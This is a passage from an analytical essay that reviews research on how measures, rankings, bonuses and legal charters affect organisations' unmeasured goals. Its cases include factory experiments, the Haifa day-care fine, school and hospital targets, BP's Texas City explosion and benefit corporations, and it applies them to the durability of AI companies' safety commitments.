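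Rankings also put a company under pressure to match its rivals. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied American law schools and used the term "reactivity" for the way people change their behaviour in response to being measured. Schools broke their rank down into components, picked the ones they could most easily control and set targets for applicants' test scores and grades. *Law schools try to bend published rankings, study finds*, in the Spokane Journal of Business, reports that some schools manipulated their statistics and others redefined their goals in terms of the rankings. Schools founded to promote public service or serve disadvantaged students had to compromise that mission or lose their standing as good law schools.

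Law schools' response to rankings is the closest example in organizational theory to the claim about legibility pressure, because the schools compromised their missions in response to a public ranking that didn't measure them. But law schools suffer when they fall in the rankings, whereas a safety ranking would reshape an AI company only if customers, recruits or regulators acted on it.

### What the theories predict and what would count against them

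The following predictions are inferences from the theories, applied to safety commitments.

| Mechanism | What weakens | Is the change announced? | Do staff notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling of policy from practice | Practice that outsiders can't judge, while the wording survives | No | Yes, but they treat it as normal |
| Decoupling of means from ends | Protection whose steps are easier to check than its effects | No, because the company is complying | Perhaps a few specialists |
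| Normalization of deviance, with structural secrecy | Limits that people can breach without obvious harm | Only internally, as approved exceptions | Some object early, most adjust |
| Drift toward the boundary | Expensive or tiresome protections that have backups | No | They notice their own shortcuts but not the total |
| Short-sighted learning | Protection against rare, late or distant harm | Often, as an improvement | Yes, and they think it justified |
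| Reactivity to audits and rankings | Whatever the score leaves out | Sometimes, as a new strategy | Yes |

Structural secrecy alone cannot explain Zhu's finding that AI companies announce weakenings less often than strengthenings.

The main objection to these theories is that they can fit almost any outcome after the fact. They can explain a company abolishing its review as drift and a company keeping it as ceremony. Levinthal and March describe a trap in which success stops an organisation from experimenting and another in which failure makes it experiment without end, so their theory would fit both a company that never changed its review and one that changed it every month. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, question how far scholars can stretch the idea of decoupling. The choice of cases adds to the problem, because investigators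 study organisations that have had disasters and seldom those that cut the same corners without one, and Vaughan herself warns against "the luxuries of retrospection".

The theories are more useful if we state in advance what would refute them. Meyer and Rowan predict that organisations whose work is hard to judge will avoid inspection. Decoupling of policy from practice would therefore be less plausible if an AI company regularly invited outsiders to inspect its safety reviews and delayed releases because of what they found. Decoupling of means from ends would be the wrong diagnosis if results from independent checks on the same dangers improved along with the company's own results. Normalization of deviance would not fit if reviewers kept returning to the original limit after harmless breaches.

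Rasmussen's model implies that protections should shrink faster when money or time is short, and more slowly once staff can see how close they are to the limit of safe operation. The model would be wrong if neither made a difference. Short-sighted learning should lead companies to cut a review after a long period without incidents, so cuts made right after a near miss would need another explanation. Reactivity would be in doubt if safety work that a ranking doesn't score held up as well after the ranking appeared as before.

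Internal documents could rule out the innocent mechanisms in a particular case by showing that executives understood the danger, knew the review had failed to deal with it and released the model anyway to beat a competitor. That would be deliberate wrongdoing, which Vaughan rejected as an explanation for Challenger.

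## Experiments on measured and unmeasured goals

Experiments are less open than case histories to after-the-fact explanations, because researchers randomly assign some people to work under a measure or a bonus and compare them with the rest. Some experiments also keep the neglected work equally hard for everyone, so differences in difficulty cannot explain why people neglect it.

Experimenters have tested two ways a measured goal could displace an unmeasured one. People may confuse the measure with the goal, or they may understand the difference but pursue the measure because they are paid for it.

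### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Surrogation means treating a measure as if it were the goal it represents. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* gives the example of someone who judges their health only by a daily step count and neglects nutrition, posture and mental health. A manager who surrogates is not cheating, because they sincerely believe the goal is being met, whereas the police officers in Muller's example know that downgrading crimes does not make the streets safer.

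Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure of a strategy as the strategy itself. They drew on a psychological theory that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. For example, a manager asked whether customers are happy might instead answer whether the satisfaction score went up. As they predicted, surrogation was more common when a manager's pay depended on one measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. Perhaps seeing several measures conflict reminds managers that none of them is the strategy.

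Experiments with pay cannot easily isolate surrogation, the confusion of a measure with the strategy it stands for, because managers may chase the score simply for the money. *Surrogation*, a talk at the Erasmus Research Institute of Management, reported that the mere presence of a measure led managers to surrogate even when no pay depended on it, apparently because thinking about the measure takes less mental effort than thinking about the strategy. A brain-imaging experiment, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, fits this explanation. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategy. This is evidence that measures seem more concrete to people, but not that anyone made a worse decision as a result.

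*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013), a follow-up study, found that managers who helped select a strategy surrogated less. Deliberating about the strategy without selecting it did not have this effect, which surprised the researchers. If this carries over to AI companies, the people who wrote a safety framework should be less likely than executives who joined later to confuse a passed test with an acceptable risk, and discussing the framework with those executives might not help much.

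Mandy Cheng, Linda Chang and Kelly Wang tested another remedy in *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023). They varied how flexible a measurement system was and how quickly the business environment changed, and found that flexibility significantly affected surrogation in decisions about new products.

A company that uses several measures, or adjusts them as circumstances change, is harder to compare with its rivals or its own past. Distant investors and regulators would usually prefer a few fixed numbers. Legibility pressure may therefore push companies toward the kind of measurement that makes surrogation worse, although none of these experiments included a distant investor.

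### Paying factory workers for quantity

The multitask problem can arise without anyone being confused. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) looked for it in five clock and electronics factories in Fujian, China. The 126 workers they studied did simple jobs on their own, such as packing alarms or fitting parts into clocks. Managers recorded each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5% of the items for quality and kept no record of who had made them, so a careless worker ran almost no risk of being caught.

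A session typically lasted three days. After a baseline round under normal conditions, half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The target was on average 24% above normal output, and the bonus was roughly 40% of base pay. The other workers received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped. Inspectors hired by the researchers secretly checked every item and traced each defect to the worker responsible.

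Hourly output rose by 25.6% over the baseline with the bonus and by 9.4% with the encouraging letter, so the money added about 16 percentage points. Hong and colleagues also report that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72.4% compared with the letter.

The 72.4% figure needs some care, partly because the raw averages show a smaller increase. The average defect rate was 0.9% at baseline, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. The rate was therefore about a third higher with the bonus than with the letter, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. The 72.4% comes from a regression that compares each worker with their own earlier record, which is fairer because the factories differed. But the regression uses the logarithm of the defect rate, and zero has no logarithm. About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, so the researchers added one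 ten-millionth to every rate. On that scale, going from no defects to a rate of 1% counts as a change about 17 times as large as going from 1% to 2%.

Hong and colleagues report that their results hold under different adjustments and are qualitatively the same when they use the defect rate itself. The bonus probably made the work worse, but 72.4% is an unreliable estimate of how much.

The workers may have neglected quality, or faster work may simply produce more mistakes. In the regression, the encouraging letter raised output without raising defects, which suggests that workers could speed up and stay careful if they weren't paid to put speed ahead of care. In the raw averages, however, defects also rose with the letter, which suggests that faster work itself produces more mistakes.

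Output still rose after subtracting the defective work. A factory making cheap clocks might accept more defects in exchange for more output, but that trade would be much worse if a single defect could cause a disaster.

The effects also differed widely between factories. At the three that normally paid a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%, estimated by the same method. At the two that already paid piece rates (a sum for each unit), the bonus raised output by only 3.7% and had no statistically significant effect on defects. The version that Hong and colleagues published in 2018 likewise reports a significant loss of quality only among workers on flat wages.

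Their tentative explanation is that piece-rate workers were already producing nearly as much as they could. Under the multitask model, these workers would also have cut back on quality before the researchers arrived. Similarly, an investigator who began watching an AI company after years of competition over release dates could see no further decline and wrongly conclude that competition had done no harm. The explanation is uncertain, though, because the researchers did not assign the factories' normal pay systems at random.

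### What workers believe about monitoring

Several earlier field experiments had found no loss of quality when employers paid for quantity. Hong and colleagues think this was mainly because the workers knew their employer could see the quality of their work. In 2012, Hossain and List reported a similar experiment in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no trade-off.

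Chetty, Saez and Sandor found the same contrast within a single job in an experiment at an economics journal. The journal paid its referees, the academics who assess submitted papers, to send in their reports on time. The reports arrived faster, and the quality of the referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not fall. But their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know who had written them, became slightly shorter.

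Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, tried to reconcile the conflicting results. In their experiments, workers on a piece rate produced better work than workers on a flat wage, the reverse of what the standard model predicts. They argue that workers often don't know how well an employer can monitor them. An employer who couldn't check quality would be foolish to pay by the piece, so workers take the piece rate as a sign that the employer can check it.

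Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose careless work is worth 2 yuan a day to a worker on a flat wage, because it saves effort, and 4 yuan to a worker on a piece rate, because it also brings in more money. Getting caught costs 40 yuan. Careless work is worthwhile if the worker thinks the daily chance of getting caught is below 5% on the flat wage, or below 10% on the piece rate. A worker who puts the chance at 3% will be careless under either system. But if the switch to a piece rate convinces that worker that the chance is 15%, the quality of the work will improve.

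This could explain why the Fujian workers behaved differently. They were regular employees who knew how inspection worked, and most had seen similar bonuses in busy seasons, so they learned little from the new bonus about their chance of getting caught.

Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013), in *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, varied the monitoring directly. They hired 60 students in Shenzhen, 59 of whom finished, to type survey answers into a computer. The researchers had the answers on file from an earlier project, so they could count every mistake. They randomly assigned the students to a morning shift, in which managers checked half of the workers each day, or an afternoon shift, in which managers checked a tenth. For the first seven working days, everyone earned a flat 50 yuan a day, and managers only reprimanded workers they caught making mistakes. For the next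 ten, everyone earned 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, minus a fine for errors if managers checked their work that day.

The fine was small. A student who completed 50 questionnaires with 4% of entries wrong would earn 60 yuan unchecked and 56.40 yuan if checked, so the expected loss was 1.80 yuan a day on the closely checked shift and 0.36 yuan on the other. Even so, when the piece rate began, errors rose among the loosely checked students and fell among the closely checked ones. The difference was about a third of a percentage point, against an overall error rate of 3% to 4%. The loosely checked students also typed more.

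Careful typing took the same effort on both shifts, so the experiment comes close to the equal-effort comparison that AI companies rarely provide. The result suggests that difficulty of checking causes neglect. One weakness is that all the closely checked students worked in the morning. The gap opened only when the pay changed, so a steady difference between morning and afternoon workers could not explain it, but the two shifts might have reacted differently to the new pay for some reason other than checking.

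While the students were on a flat wage, closer checking did not reduce errors. It reduced output, perhaps because the students found supervision without rewards demotivating. Checking improved quality only when their pay depended on what the checker found. If AI companies work the same way, publishing an audit of a company's safety work would achieve little unless customers, investors or regulators acted on it.

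### A fine that increased lateness

In these workplace experiments, better observation either protected quality or did not harm it. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a case in which attaching a number to an obligation weakened it. The study followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parent was late. The contract specified no penalty for lateness. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then a little under three dollars, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. They removed the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

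The following averages, calculated from the figures for individual centres, are late pickups per centre per week.

| Centres | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres that fined it and stayed high after the fine ended.

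Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say that they cannot distinguish between them with their data. One is that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they were late. Before it, parents who were often late might have feared something worse, such as the centre expelling their child. They inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen, and still believed this after the fine ended. The other explanation is that parents had thought the teacher was doing them a favour, which they should not abuse, but felt free to buy as much lateness as they liked once it had a price.

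Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar effect when they paid people to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. All participants received 60 shekels for taking part. Those who also earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those who were offered only the 60 shekels.

The day-care study differs from the multitask problem because parents had no second task to neglect. Lateness had also always been easy to see, and the centres already recorded the names of late parents. The fine turned a vague duty with unknown consequences into a precise one with a small, known cost. This supports the rival view that measuring a goal can damage it, although here the damage came from the fine rather than from recording lateness.

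The fine was also very low compared with the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. The closest parallel for AI companies might be a regulator that charged a trivial fine for a missing safety document, which could make leaving it out seem like an ordinary business expense.

### From a few weeks to several years

The factory sessions lasted about three days each, the typing experiment four weeks and the day-care study 20 weeks. These are reasonable lengths for observing how people shift their effort when pay or monitoring changes. But a company's safety promise has to last for years, and in that time the company can change things that the experimenters held fixed.

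An AI company can delete a safety commitment or weaken its wording. The Fujian workers could ignore the quality standard, but they could not rewrite it, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about the changes in published safety frameworks. Nor did any participant face a competitor who would take their customers if they were too careful, so the experiments cannot show how much of an AI company's retreat from its commitments is due to competition.

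A company can also correct its mistakes. A factory that kept paying the bonus would eventually hear from customers about broken clocks, and could lower the bonus or inspect more items. The workers in Fujian probably expected their bonus to end within days, before any such correction. The loss of quality in a real company might therefore be smaller than in the experiment, if someone notices the harm soon enough to act on it.

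Changes in staff could make the loss larger. In the experiment by Heywood and colleagues, students who said they found the work meaningful made fewer errors and typed nearly 700 more words a day. The researchers called students "committed" if they found the work meaningful, thought another internship would be hard to find and had not expected much higher pay. They estimated that committed students on a flat wage with few checks would perform about as well as uncommitted ones on a piece rate with frequent checks.

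If that holds elsewhere, a company that rewarded only measured work might lose its most committed people over several years, and its unmeasured work would then get worse even if everyone who stayed behaved as before. Random assignment removes this kind of sorting from an experiment. The evidence on commitment is weaker than the evidence on monitoring, because researchers can't randomly assign attitudes, and the students who found typing meaningful may have been better at it.

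## Targets in schools, hospitals and refineries

Schools, hospitals and refineries have worked to numerical targets for years, long enough for managers to rearrange the work around them and for outsiders to notice any damage. But apart from one trial in Kenya, nobody assigned these targets at random, which makes their effects harder to isolate.

### Tested and untested subjects

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required American states to test children in reading and mathematics every year from third to eighth grade, and it penalised schools whose scores fell short. When the Center on Education Policy, a research group, surveyed school districts in 2007, 44% said they had taken time from other parts of the elementary school day, such as science, social studies, art and recess. The cuts averaged nearly half an hour a day.

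To estimate what districts would have done without the law, which a survey cannot show, Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2013) compared states where the penalties were new with states that already had similar systems. They found that the law moved teaching time from science and social studies to reading without changing the total time spent on core subjects, as the multitask model predicts.

Children did not necessarily learn less of the untested subjects, though. Florida graded schools from A to F and did not count science toward the grade. Winters, Trivitt and Greene (2010) found that the threat facing schools with an F raised their pupils' science scores too. Perhaps children who read better also learn more science, in which case teaching one subject helps with the other.

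Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) randomly chose 50 of 100 rural primary schools in Kenya and offered their teachers prizes for good results in district exams. The prizes were worth roughly a fifth to two-fifths of a month's salary, and a pupil who missed the exam counted against the school. Over two years, more pupils sat the exams and scores on them rose, but scores on separate exams with no prizes attached did not. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more exam-preparation sessions.

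Good teaching took as much effort in the schools with prizes as in those without, so that effort cannot explain why only scores on the rewarded exam improved. The prizes did little for the children's education, but they did not erode it, since the researchers did not find that teachers neglected their other work more than before.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 the British government gave each English hospital trust a public rating of zero to three stars, based largely on waiting times, and managers of badly rated hospitals risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collected evidence that hospitals gamed the system. At Bristol Eye Hospital, the waiting-time target covered only new patients. The hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost vision over two years. Elsewhere, patients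 waited in ambulances outside emergency departments because the four-hour limit on their stay began only when they entered.

The economist Carol Propper and her colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not punish managers in this way. They reported in 2008 that waits had fallen in England relative to Scotland. In 2010 they looked for the harm critics feared, and found that hospitals had not diverted effort from less closely monitored care and that patients were no less healthy when they left.

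Both accounts can be right. Twenty-five patients at one eye hospital would not show up in national figures, and Propper and colleagues could look for harm only where hospitals kept usable records. Even so, their result is evidence against the idea that a target always damages whatever it leaves out. It helped that patients cared about waiting itself, so shorter waits achieved part of the real goal, whereas an AI company can run more safety tests without making anyone safer.

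### Two kinds of refinery safety

Refineries resemble AI companies more closely than schools or hospitals do, because the worst harm they can cause is rare and catastrophic. The industry distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing the leaks, corrosion and excess pressure that can cause an explosion.

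Personal safety is easy to measure. American companies must record injuries, and the standard rate is the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers per year, so a manager in London can compare any two refineries in the United States. Process safety, which includes preventing explosions, had no agreed measure in 2005, and explosions are too rare to affect the injury rate much.

### The injury rate at Texas City

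On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery in Texas restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. Shortly after one o'clock the liquid was 158 feet high, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed into a vent system designed in the 1950s, liquid shot out of the stack, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the vent drum. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, gave this account in its 2007 final report.

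The refinery had been getting safer by the measure BP watched, its injury rate. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that the rate was the "best ever". Three people died at the site that year, but BP's rate counted a death the same as any other recorded injury. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever". According to BP's vice-president for refining safety, executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because the injury rate had improved.

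BP set up a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, on the CSB's recommendation. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined all five of the company's American refineries and concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, which comes close to surrogation. After three accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, BP had already told the British regulator that injury figures could give "a false sense of security", but the executives who ran its US refineries kept using them.

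BP also had figures that better reflected the risk of a major accident. Texas City recorded 399 losses of containment (escapes of oil, gas or chemicals from equipment) in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. The Baker Panel found that BP tracked figures like these but apparently did not understand or accept what they indicated about that risk. BP also merged the figures of separate refineries before they reached senior executives, who therefore saw less detail. For 2004, the refining and marketing division reported "real advancements" in safety to the group's chief executive and left out the three deaths at Texas City.

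Comparison with other refineries made matters worse. Solomon Associates, a benchmarking firm, compares refineries on measures such as operating cost, staffing and equipment availability, but not on process safety. Its figures showed that Texas City spent more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity, and the site adopted a goal of closing the 25% gap. The CSB reports that a large part of the recent rise in maintenance spending came from breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Spending was high partly because the refinery was in disrepair, but managers who compared the totals treated it as waste.

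Like BP, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety regulator, judged sites by their injury rates. It concentrated on sites with high rates and conducted only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 violations that it classed as egregious and willful, and BP paid a fine of $21 million, then the largest in the agency's history.

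Texas City is the clearest case so far of legibility pressure, because comparisons made away from the site influenced what managers there did.

### How the industry learned to count leaks

Both investigations recommended better measures. One part of the Baker Panel's report criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators, which record what has already gone wrong, instead of leading indicators, such as overdue inspections, which can give warning. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2009) argued that the real problem with injury rates was instead that they measured personal safety. BP would have learned what it needed to know from a count of fires and leaks, even though that is also a lagging indicator.

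The first industry-wide definitions came in December 2007 from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineers' organisation. In CCPS's account, they became the basis of Recommended Practice 754, a voluntary standard that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, issued in April 2010. The standard sorts events into four tiers. Tier 1 covers the most serious unplanned releases, such as those that injure people or do major damage, and Tier 2 covers lesser ones. Tier 3 covers challenges to a site's safety systems, and Tier 4 covers failures of management, such as slow follow-up to audits. Keim, testifying for API, gave the formula for comparing sites of different sizes:

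rate = number of events × 200,000 / hours worked

The 200,000 hours represent 100 people working for a year, as in the injury rate.

Companies report the first two tiers publicly and use the last two only within each site, without standard definitions. Outsiders can therefore compare refineries only on releases that have already happened, and cannot see the numbers most likely to give early warning. Standard definitions would be hard to write. Even within BP, refineries counted overdue pipe inspections differently. Toledo counted the individual points where the metal's thickness is measured, while Carson counted whole piping systems, each of which could contain hundreds or thousands of points.

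The first comparable figures are from 2011, and API reports that its averages have since fallen by about a third. The size of the fall depends heavily on the starting point, because API's baseline is the average of the first two years and the Tier 1 rate was far higher in 2011 than in any later year. The table shows the change recalculated from API's averages, in each case up to the average for 2021–2025.

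| Baseline | Change in Tier 1 rate | Change in Tier 2 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012, used by API | −33% | −34% |
| 2011–2015 | −26% | −28% |
| 2012–2016 | −13% | −21% |

Refineries may have improved quickly once they started counting, and if so, leaving out 2011 hides a real success. But 2011 may have been an unlucky year, or companies may still have been learning what to report. Only 75 refineries took part that year, compared with 92 in 2025. Since 2020 the five-year averages have hardly changed, and the Tier 1 average has risen slightly. *Health & Safety*, published by AFPM, another trade association, says Tier 1 rates have halved in a decade, but that figure also covers petrochemical plants. API's five-year average for refineries fell by 26% in the ten years to 2025.

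Even a steady fall would not prove that the indicators caused it, because companies report their own events and there is no comparison group of similar refineries without the standard. Fewer leaks also would not guarantee fewer disasters. Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019) reviewed the literature in *Process safety indicators, how solid is the concept?* and concluded that the indicators do not follow logically from current theories of safety.

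Publicly reported events are too rare to show much about safety at a single refinery. The 95 refineries in the reporting group had a combined average of 88 Tier 1 events a year in 2021–2025, or fewer than one each. Gomez (2012), in *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754*, reported a statistician's estimate that a site with 2,000 workers would have one or two a year, and that roughly four-fifths of American refineries had fewer than 1,000 employees. With so few events, many sites could reliably detect a change only if the rate at least doubled. A drop from one event to none would be almost no evidence that a refinery had become safer, but its manager could still receive a bonus for it. An earlier CSB evaluation said that the standard "entirely fails to address" this problem.

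Gomez also listed process failures that the standard left out, including leaks where the safety controls worked as designed. He criticised the large majority of managers on the committee that wrote it. The steelworkers' union, which was meant to lead the work jointly with API, withdrew in August 2009 in protest at the imbalance. In 2022 CSB closed its recommendation as an "Acceptable Alternative Action". According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), the standard provided leading and lagging indicators, but the committee never included the regulators, environmental groups and community leaders that the agency had wanted.

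A month before that decision, a fire after a naphtha release killed two workers at the Toledo refinery, which BP then ran with Husky. In 2005, according to the Baker Panel's figures, Toledo had recorded 99 losses of containment, more than five times as many as Carson, Cherry Point or Whiting. CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) notes that the agency's report on the fire cited Texas City among several earlier accidents. A single fire 17 years later is not enough to show that the indicators failed, but Toledo's high number of losses of containment had long been on record.

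### Injuries and earnings forecasts

Investors compare companies every quarter by whether they meet stock-market analysts' earnings forecasts. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% when it missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent. A manager about to miss a forecast by a cent has a strong reason to make people work faster or to postpone spending on safety.

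Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether workers are injured more often when companies are under pressure to meet earnings forecasts. They used OSHA injury records from individual workplaces and identified companies that met or only just beat their forecasts. Earlier research had found that such companies are more likely to have manipulated their earnings. The sample had 35,350 observations from 868 companies, each covering one workplace in one year, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

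OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 was injured each year at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at other companies. That is a difference of about 46 injuries per 10,000 workers, or 12%. After controls for other differences between companies and periods, the increase was between 5% and 15%. It was associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending.

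Companies that only just met their earnings forecasts had higher injury rates than companies that beat them comfortably. Caskey and Ozel's explanation, pressure to meet forecasts, fits this pattern better than the possibility that busy workplaces have both better earnings and more accidents. If busyness were the cause, the companies that beat their forecasts comfortably should have had the most injuries. The finding is still a correlation, and companies that only just meet a forecast may differ from others in ways that the controls missed.

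This result does not fit well with the claim that safety commitments erode because they are hard to measure. Injuries are among the easiest safety outcomes to count, and these companies were already counting them, yet safety still gave way. The companies put earnings first because more depended on them, which suggests that incentives explain the result. Attention from outsiders may also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, and that local analysts matter more than distant ones. It also finds that managers are more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts take part. Analysts can apparently press for higher earnings while also discouraging carelessness, provided they can see it.

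### Uncounted or expensive

At the Texas City refinery, the safety work that BP counted was also cheap. In 2004 the refinery collected 48,000 reports from its programme of observing people at work, which cost little compared with replacing old equipment. In 2002, BP engineers had proposed connecting the vent system to a flare, which would have burned escaping vapour safely, but the company chose a cheaper option. In 1999 and again in 2005, BP set a target of cutting budgets by 25%. The central training department shrank from 28 staff to eight.

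The CSB concluded that cost-cutting and pressure for production had impaired process safety. BP had not asked the Baker Panel to find the causes of the explosion, and the panel could not establish whether the company had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to cut costs.

Consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 of the refinery's employees shortly before the explosion. They wrote that managers paid closer attention to individual safety because it "counted" for or against them during their time in the job. They also wrote that saving money on the condition of the equipment was more acceptable because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch".

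Cost to the company cannot be the whole explanation, because neglect was already expensive. By August 2004, process-safety failures at Texas City had cost BP $136 million that year. The following February, the refinery's managers asked executives to restore $41 million of the latest budget cuts, less than a third of what those failures had cost. Maintenance looked expensive because the savings from cutting it appeared in the budget at once, while the resulting losses came later and often appeared in a different account. How much a safety measure seems to cost therefore depends partly on what the company measures. Rasmussen describes much the same situation, in which cost pressure pushes work toward an unseen limit.

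After the explosion, the number of overdue inspections at Texas City, in the categories the refinery tracked, fell from 1,788 in 2004 to 133 in 2005. BP had clearly been able to do the work. But regulators and investigators were now watching, and BP was also spending more, so either the scrutiny or the spending could explain the drop.

A change in the bonus scheme offers a cleaner comparison. The refinery aimed to complete 90% of the corrections required under its process-safety programme, and in 2002 it completed 95%. In 2003, BP removed the completion rate from the bonus formula. That left the injury rate as the only safety measure, with a weight of 10%, against 50% for cost. By 2004 the completion rate had fallen to 79%, and the process-safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula.

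The corrections presumably cost about as much to make in 2004 as in 2002, and the refinery kept counting them. Only the bonus for making them had gone, so the decline looks like neglect of work that was no longer rewarded. But this is one figure from one site during a period of financial pressure, and it may exaggerate the change. The CSB found that staff at Texas City often ticked off safety tasks they had not done, and they had more reason to do so while the ticks counted toward a bonus.

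## Benefit corporations and their stated purposes

BP could drop process safety from its bonus formula because the company alone had decided to include it. Some companies try to make a goal harder to drop by writing it into their charter, the legal document that states the company's purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, a goal that would be harder to measure than most.

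A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter legally includes a public purpose alongside shareholder interests. OpenAI's main business is one. If the law can preserve a goal that can't be measured, we would expect it to do so in these companies.

### What directors must do and who can sue

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the specific benefit in the charter, but it doesn't set how much weight each should get. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that seriously discussed humanity's long-term benefit and then chose the more profitable option would probably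 meet it.

The people the purpose is supposed to help cannot sue, because directors owe them no duty. Shareholders can sue if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, if that is less. For a large company, the second threshold is much lower. According to the figures in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Anthropic had about 17 billion shares, so 2% would be roughly 340 million. Each co-founder has about 240 million, so none of them could have met the 2% threshold alone. Now that the company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough.

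Winning such a suit would still be hard, and a court could more easily order a board to consider a purpose than decide whether the board had served it. A shareholder could also sue under the same duty if a board cared too little about profit. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is different because he asked the court to enforce the commitments its founders made when they set it up as a charity, rather than a benefit corporation's duty to balance profit with its stated purpose.

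Many other states follow a model statute developed by B Lab, a nonprofit. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) compares the reports that the two laws require.

| | Delaware | Model statute |
|---|---|---|
| How often | At least every two years | Every year |
| Who can read it | Shareholders | Anyone, free of charge |
| Standard for judging progress | The board's own | A third party's |
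| Outside audit | Not required | Not required |

Delaware requires a benefit corporation's board to set objectives, adopt standards to measure progress, report facts based on those standards and assess its own success. But the board can choose standards it expects to meet. B Lab's policy director told Murray that Delaware's reporting rules were weaker than B Lab wanted.

B Lab also certifies companies as "B Corps", which people often confuse with benefit corporations. A B Corp can have any legal form, but it must meet B Lab's standards for social and environmental performance and pay B Lab a fee. "Benefit corporation" is a legal status, which a company can acquire without anyone checking how it behaves.

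### Missing reports and varied charters

In July 2014, Murray looked for the reports of 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in Virginia, New York, California and Hawaii. Twenty-three no longer existed or were inactive. He searched the websites of 76 of the remaining 100 and tried to contact the other 24. Two replied, and both said they had no report. Murray found reports for eight of the 100 companies, a rate of 8%, or about 10% if the 22 that did not reply are excluded. He had expected between 30% and 60%.

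This is a problem for the claim that promises erode because they are hard to check. A short annual report costs little to produce, and anyone can check whether a company has posted it online. In the invented examples earlier, a promise of that kind survives whether promises erode because of cost or because they are hard to measure. Yet nine in ten companies did not keep this one. Murray points to the cost of learning what the law requires, scarce resources and weak enforcement. Most states specified no penalty for a missing report, and customers could not sue over one. Some of the companies may also have barely existed. One representative explained that hers was still running a pilot without revenue. Even so, the result suggests that an easily checked promise is safe only if somebody with power over the company checks it.

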